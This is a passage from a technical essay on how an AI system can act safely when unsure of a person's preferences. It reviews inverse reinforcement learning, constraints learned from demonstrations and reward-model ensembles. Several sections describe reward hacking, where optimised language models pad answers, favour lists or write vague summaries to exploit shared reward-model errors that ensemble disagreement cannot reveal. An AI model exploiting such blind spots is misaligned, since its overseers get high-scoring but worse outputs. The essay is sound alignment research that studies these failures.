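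The remedy is to assume something that behaviour alone can't establish. In the Bayesian formula, the assumption is that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people choose good options more often than bad ones. If an owner keeps choosing to archive files, those choices are then evidence against the hypothesis that they hate archiving. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But such judgements vary between cultures, and even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values.

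### New conditions and wrong models of choice

Much ambiguity remains after the sign is settled. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much for the standard models of human choice. As long as the assistant acts in the environment where it observed the person, all the reward functions that fit the person's behavior have the same optimal policies.

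The unanimity rule often requires knowing more than which action is best, because it compares each action with the default, and neither may be the best. If the owner is perfectly rational and always deletes, the assistant learns that deletion is best, but not whether archiving is better than leaving the files alone. If the owner makes random mistakes, and so usually deletes, occasionally archives and very rarely leaves the files alone, the assistant can infer the full ranking from how often the owner chooses each option.

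Hypotheses that agree under the old conditions can disagree when conditions change. Suppose an archiving tool works 90% of the time, and archiving is worth 3 on average. Now add $x$ to the reward when the tool succeeds and subtract $9x$ when it fails. The average is still 3, since $0.9x - 0.1 \times 9x = 0$, so the owner's choices can't reveal $x$. If an update raises the success rate to 95%, the average becomes $3 + 0.5x$, which is 53 if $x$ is 100 and −47 if $x$ is −100. The improved tool is therefore unacceptable under some hypothesis that fits all the old data. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the dynamics or the weight given to later rewards changes at all, the reward functions that fit the data can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. Excluding the silly cases here would take another assumption, such as that success is no worse than failure.

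The model of human choice may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate show that the noisy-choice model still identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in $\beta$. A model that assumes people choose perfectly is not robust to any error in that assumption.

Procrastination violates even the weaker condition. An owner who would be better off archiving the files, but usually puts it off, appears to prefer leaving them alone. The true hypothesis then loses probability with each observation, and the assistant becomes more confident that archiving is unwelcome. This mistake only wastes disk space, but if an owner habitually clicks "delete" without looking, the same mistake would rule out the hypothesis that the owner wants to keep the files, and the assistant would no longer have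 to avoid deleting them. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors.

### Evidence that cannot separate two hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of two hypotheses as

$$\frac{P(i \mid D)}{P(j \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid i)}{P(D \mid j)} \times \frac{P(i)}{P(j)}$$

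If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the ratio stays at its prior value. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the owner treasures photographs, and the disk has only ever held logs. After a thousand decisions about logs, the probability is still 10%. That is desirable if a folder of photographs turns up tomorrow. But a pointless hypothesis, such as that the owner objects to archiving on 29 February, also stays in the set if its prior probability was high enough to include it.

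Seeing how someone acts in new kinds of situations can help rule out hypotheses about their preferences. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who moves from A to B, either because they like B or because they dislike A. Offering a third place, C, could separate the two, since a person who only wants to leave A might go there instead. Shehab and colleagues themselves narrow the possibilities by assuming that rewards rarely change over time or depend on only a few features. These assumptions are a good way to choose one readable explanation, but the rejected ones may still be true, so a cautious assistant shouldn't drop them on those grounds.

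### Safe behaviour without a list

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start from demonstrations instead of a list of hypotheses. The demonstrators pursue different goals but respect the same unknown limits, like drivers who take different routes through the same traffic. The paper summarises each policy by its average features $f(\pi)$, such as speed or distance from other cars, and writes each limit as $\phi \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi$, where the weights $\phi$ and the threshold $\xi$ are both unknown.

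If the demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are all safe, so is any policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs. For weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1,

$$\phi \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, \xi = \xi$$

The argument applies to every limit that the demonstrations satisfy, so such a policy is acceptable under every one of infinitely many hypotheses, without anyone having to write them down.

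Suppose the features are the numbers of files moved and deleted in a week, and the owner's records show three acceptable weeks: (0, 0), (10, 2) and (4, 6). The safe set is the triangle with these corners. Moving 7 files and deleting 4 is halfway between the last two weeks, so it is safe. Moving 7 and deleting 5 is outside the triangle. The limit "twice the files moved plus three times the files deleted must not exceed 26" fits all three recorded weeks but forbids this week, whose total is 29. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the safe set, some limit fits the records but forbids that policy, so no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

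The set can exclude even mild actions. Moving 5 files and deleting none is outside the triangle, because the records are consistent with an owner who requires at least one deletion for every five files moved. If we assume that moving or deleting fewer files is never worse, this action becomes safe, because moving 5 and deleting 1 is inside the triangle.

Their algorithm computes the boundary of the set from the demonstrations, then looks for the policy inside it that earns the most reward on a new task. On small grids with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells, it consistently found safe policies over 100 random seeds, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. One reason is that the best policy within a set of limits may have to be random. An ordinary reward function always has a best policy that isn't random, and that policy may break the limits.

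In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to go straight. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. It also stayed safe when the other drivers were much more aggressive than in the demonstrations. When the search found no policy inside the set, the car stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned nothing. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. These results come from five seeds and simulated demonstrators.

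The method needs demonstrations that are safe and features that capture what matters. In the file example, deleting a family photograph counts the same as deleting a temporary file. The limits also apply only to averages, like the robot's cost limit.

### Checking the set

A designer can test a list of hypotheses against judgements that were not used to build it. The owner reviews some proposed actions, and the designer counts the actions that the owner rejects but every hypothesis accepts, and those that the owner welcomes but some hypothesis vetoes. Errors of the first kind suggest that the list is too narrow, and errors of the second kind suggest that it is too wide. If 100 randomly chosen actions produce no errors of the first kind, the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one error about 95% of the time. This estimate applies only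 to actions like those tested, so a test on actions involving logs would not show the error rate for actions involving photographs.

A deliberate search for missing hypotheses therefore makes sense. The designer can ask people and several different language models why the owner might still object to the actions that the rule permits, add the plausible objections, and repeat. The share of objections that have come up only once gives a rough estimate of how much is still missing. If 10 of 200 objections have come up only once, there is about a 5% chance that the next one will be new, provided that the sources don't all miss the same objections.

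Finally, the designer can vary the prior. Hypothesis 3's prior of 0.3 was only illustrative. If it had been below about 0.17, with the rest still split 4 to 3 between hypotheses 1 and 2, the owner's remark about the full disk would have removed hypothesis 3 from the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.05$, and the assistant could have deleted the files. When reasonable priors lead to opposite verdicts on an irreversible action, the assistant should ask the owner first.

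## What experiments with reward-model ensembles show

The largest experiments on acting under several learned reward functions come from training language models. Researchers train several *reward models*, together called a *reward-model ensemble*, on people's judgements and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. One way to use the ensemble is to judge each answer by its lowest score, which comes close to rejecting any answer that even one model scores poorly.

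### How optimising a reward model goes wrong

To train a reward model, researchers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. They then adjust a copy of a language model until its scores $r$ predict those choices, usually through the same noisy-choice formula as before, which for two answers and $\beta = 1$ becomes

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

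so that a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Next, they optimise a second language model to produce answers with high scores. The simplest method is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

At first the answers improve by people's standards too. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the search increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates. This is *overoptimisation*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one.

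Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgements. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and then scored the answers that those smaller models favoured. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

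$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised language model and the original. (This $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are just constants fitted to the data.) If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and is back where it started at $d \approx 7.4$. Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

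### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give answer B a score of 1.5.

| Combined score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A, although one model objects strongly. The other two methods favour B.

Like maximin, taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if the models' scores share a zero point, and the training formula doesn't set one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to sum to zero. A score of zero then corresponds roughly to a typical answer to the prompt.

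### The early experiments

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) asked whether disagreement in an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong. They trained copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred, giving each copy a new random final layer and a random half of the comparisons. They used a model trained on all the human data as the judge, so they knew the right answers exactly.

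Disagreement among the models correlated only weakly with their error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for three models and 0.36 for 42, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test with human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They studied only summaries, and they thought thousands of models might do better.

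*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported more encouraging results. The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the ensemble's scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or penalising variance. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, all three methods beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

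Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, and performance fell noticeably.

This is good evidence that ensembles protect against random errors in training. But the labels were flipped at random, and human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is long.

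Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and varied the models more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. For a given task, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the three tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

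They then compared ensembles of five models on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by the average single model beat those of the unoptimised language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose models shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose models were pretrained separately. Taking the minimum score generally worked worse than other ways of combining scores, although it slightly beat the mean for smaller models on this task. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum generally does worse because it discards all but one score.

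Reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors, persisted even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's dialogue answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the original data. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem.

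Reward models that share pretraining share mistakes because fine-tuning adds only a little information about preferences to everything the model has already learned about language. If the pretrained model barely separates thorough answers from long ones, all the reward models fine-tuned from it are likely to reward length. Separate pretraining weakens this effect, but Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models still shared a design, a source of text and a set of human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, which is where optimisation takes the answers.

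### When five models miss the same harm

Suppose each of five models misses a certain kind of harm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about 0.03%. If their errors coincide completely, all five miss it 20% of the time, so the ensemble is no better than one model at detecting that harm.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that 10% of the time the harm takes a form that no model detects, and that otherwise each model misses it independently with probability 1/9. Each model still misses the harm 20% of the time, but all five miss it about 10% of the time, and adding more such models can't bring that rate below 10%.

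Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real errors coincide. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had also labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as

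$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent models. Classifying sentences is a different task from spotting harm, and some of the items divided the human labellers too. Still, the panel had more variety than most reward-model ensembles, and a test with preferences between answers gave almost the same figure, 2.0.

### Experiments from 2026

The ensemble method closest to a veto comes from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate parts, train one version of the language model on each, and make the probability of an answer proportional to the lowest probability that any version gives it, after a correction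 for each prompt. Leaving that correction aside, the exact procedure is:

1. Draw an answer from one version.
2. Divide the lowest probability that any version gives this answer by the probability from the version that produced it. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the result is 0.2.
3. Output the answer with that probability, and otherwise start again.

The procedure almost never outputs an answer that even one version would almost never give. If the versions have little in common, it may run for a long time without producing an answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could then reply "I do not know," but they leave this for future work.

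They tested a faster approximation, which takes the minimum word by word, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the ensemble improved and levelled off. The best Llama and Mistral models trained with the ensemble beat the original models 76.1% and 87.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two rival methods.

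The proof behind the method covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and it requires far more versions than the experiments used. Even 10 prompts with 10 possible answers each would need 35 versions for a 95% guarantee under its formula. Two or three were enough in the experiments, and larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each version had less data to learn from.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a range of scores. They adjust the range on separate data so that it contains the human rating about 90% of the time. During training, an answer with a wide range would have less influence. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and a good reply scores 8 while a padded one wrongly scores 20. A common training method compares each score with the average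 for its group of replies, here 9, so it would discourage the good reply and strongly encourage the padded one.

The experiments used a reward model built on Llama 3 and three sets of human or AI ratings. On the half of the answers where each method was most confident, the proposed model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for an ensemble. The paper's abstract also says the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments only tested predictions of existing ratings and didn't involve training a language model against the scores. The model's uncertainty ranges may also become unreliable once training produces unfamiliar answers.

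Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement between the models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model adds 2 points to any answer written as a list. Their scores are then identical to those accurate models would give if lists really were worth 2 points more, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

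They also calculate how much search can exploit an average of $J$ models. Suppose that the models' errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If the system picks the best of $K$ answers, it overrates its choice on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, five models and 32 answers, the limit is about 2.0. Adding any number of models with the same correlation lowers it only to about 1.9, while searching through 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises it to about 2.9.

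In one test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models scored the answers. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when using each answer's lowest score and 7.5% when using the best single model. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The ensemble did slightly better than its members on average, but the test was too small to show which way of combining scores was better. Maths problems are also a poor stand-in for preferences because each has one right answer.

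### Training noise and differences in values

The members of these ensembles differ in their random seeds, pretraining or share of the data, but all are trained to predict the typical judgement of one pool of raters. This kind of variety works for the race car's five networks, because the car has only one set of dynamics, but not for finding out what one person might want.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. A reward model that fits their choices scores long answers higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Five models trained with different seeds will all learn roughly this difference, so the minimum of their scores will also favour long answers. None of the five represents the preference of the 30%. The experiment with flipped labels went further and treated all disagreement among raters as noise. Under the unanimity rule, the two preferences would be separate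 hypotheses.

Choosing the answer with the highest minimum is also a form of maximin, which is an objective, whereas the unanimity rule is a constraint. Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the minimum did worse than the mean is therefore evidence about maximin, but it provides very little evidence about the unanimity rule.

The results on shared errors do apply to this rule. If none of the plausible hypotheses accounts for the harm an action causes, the action is acceptable under all of them, and the rule permits it. The system is more likely to find such an action when it searches more widely for useful ones.

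### An experiment that would test the rule

A direct test needs hypotheses that differ in what people want, and a true preference that the system doesn't see. The following design is the author's own:

1. Ask several hundred people to rate the possible outcomes of the same tasks, such as clearing out a copy of a disk. They rate each outcome relative to leaving everything alone.
2. Sort most of these people into about 20 groups with similar wishes, and train one reward model for each group.
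3. For each trial, pick one of the remaining people. Give the system that person's request and a few of their past choices, and let it work out the probability of each group's reward function.
4. Apply each decision rule to the same probabilities and the same menu of actions. The rules should include expected value, the unanimity rule, maximin, a moral parliament and a mixture of the average and the worst tenth.
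5. Score the chosen action by the hidden person's own ratings. *Harm* is how often, and by how much, the result is worse than leaving things alone. *Usefulness* is the average gain, with a gain of zero when the system does nothing.

Half of the trials should leave out the group closest to the hidden person, because the rule's guarantee fails when the person's true preferences are not among the hypotheses. The experimenters should also vary the number of available actions from ten to a thousand, to see how quickly a wider search finds harms that every hypothesis misses. A comparison with an ordinary ensemble of 20 models, trained on everyone's ratings with different seeds, would show how much of any benefit comes from having distinct hypotheses.

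Harm should be rare, so the test needs many trials. Distinguishing a 2% harm rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 independent trials per rule, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. A cheaper first version could follow the gold-model experiments and have language models play people, each with a written set of wishes. Kohli's results are a reason to check a sample of those trials with real people, since the simulated people and the reward models may overlook the same things.

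A system that never acts would cause no harm, so the rules should be compared by how useful they are at the same rate of harm. The experimenters could match those rates by adjusting each rule's caution, for example by changing how unlikely a hypothesis must be before the unanimity rule drops it. The most important comparison is with a simple rule that acts only when the average value exceeds the default by some margin. If that rule is as useful as the unanimity rule at every rate of harm, including when the true group is missing, the vetoes add nothing. If the unanimity rule does better mainly when the probabilities are wrong or the true group is missing, that would support using it where a person's wishes are hardest to predict.
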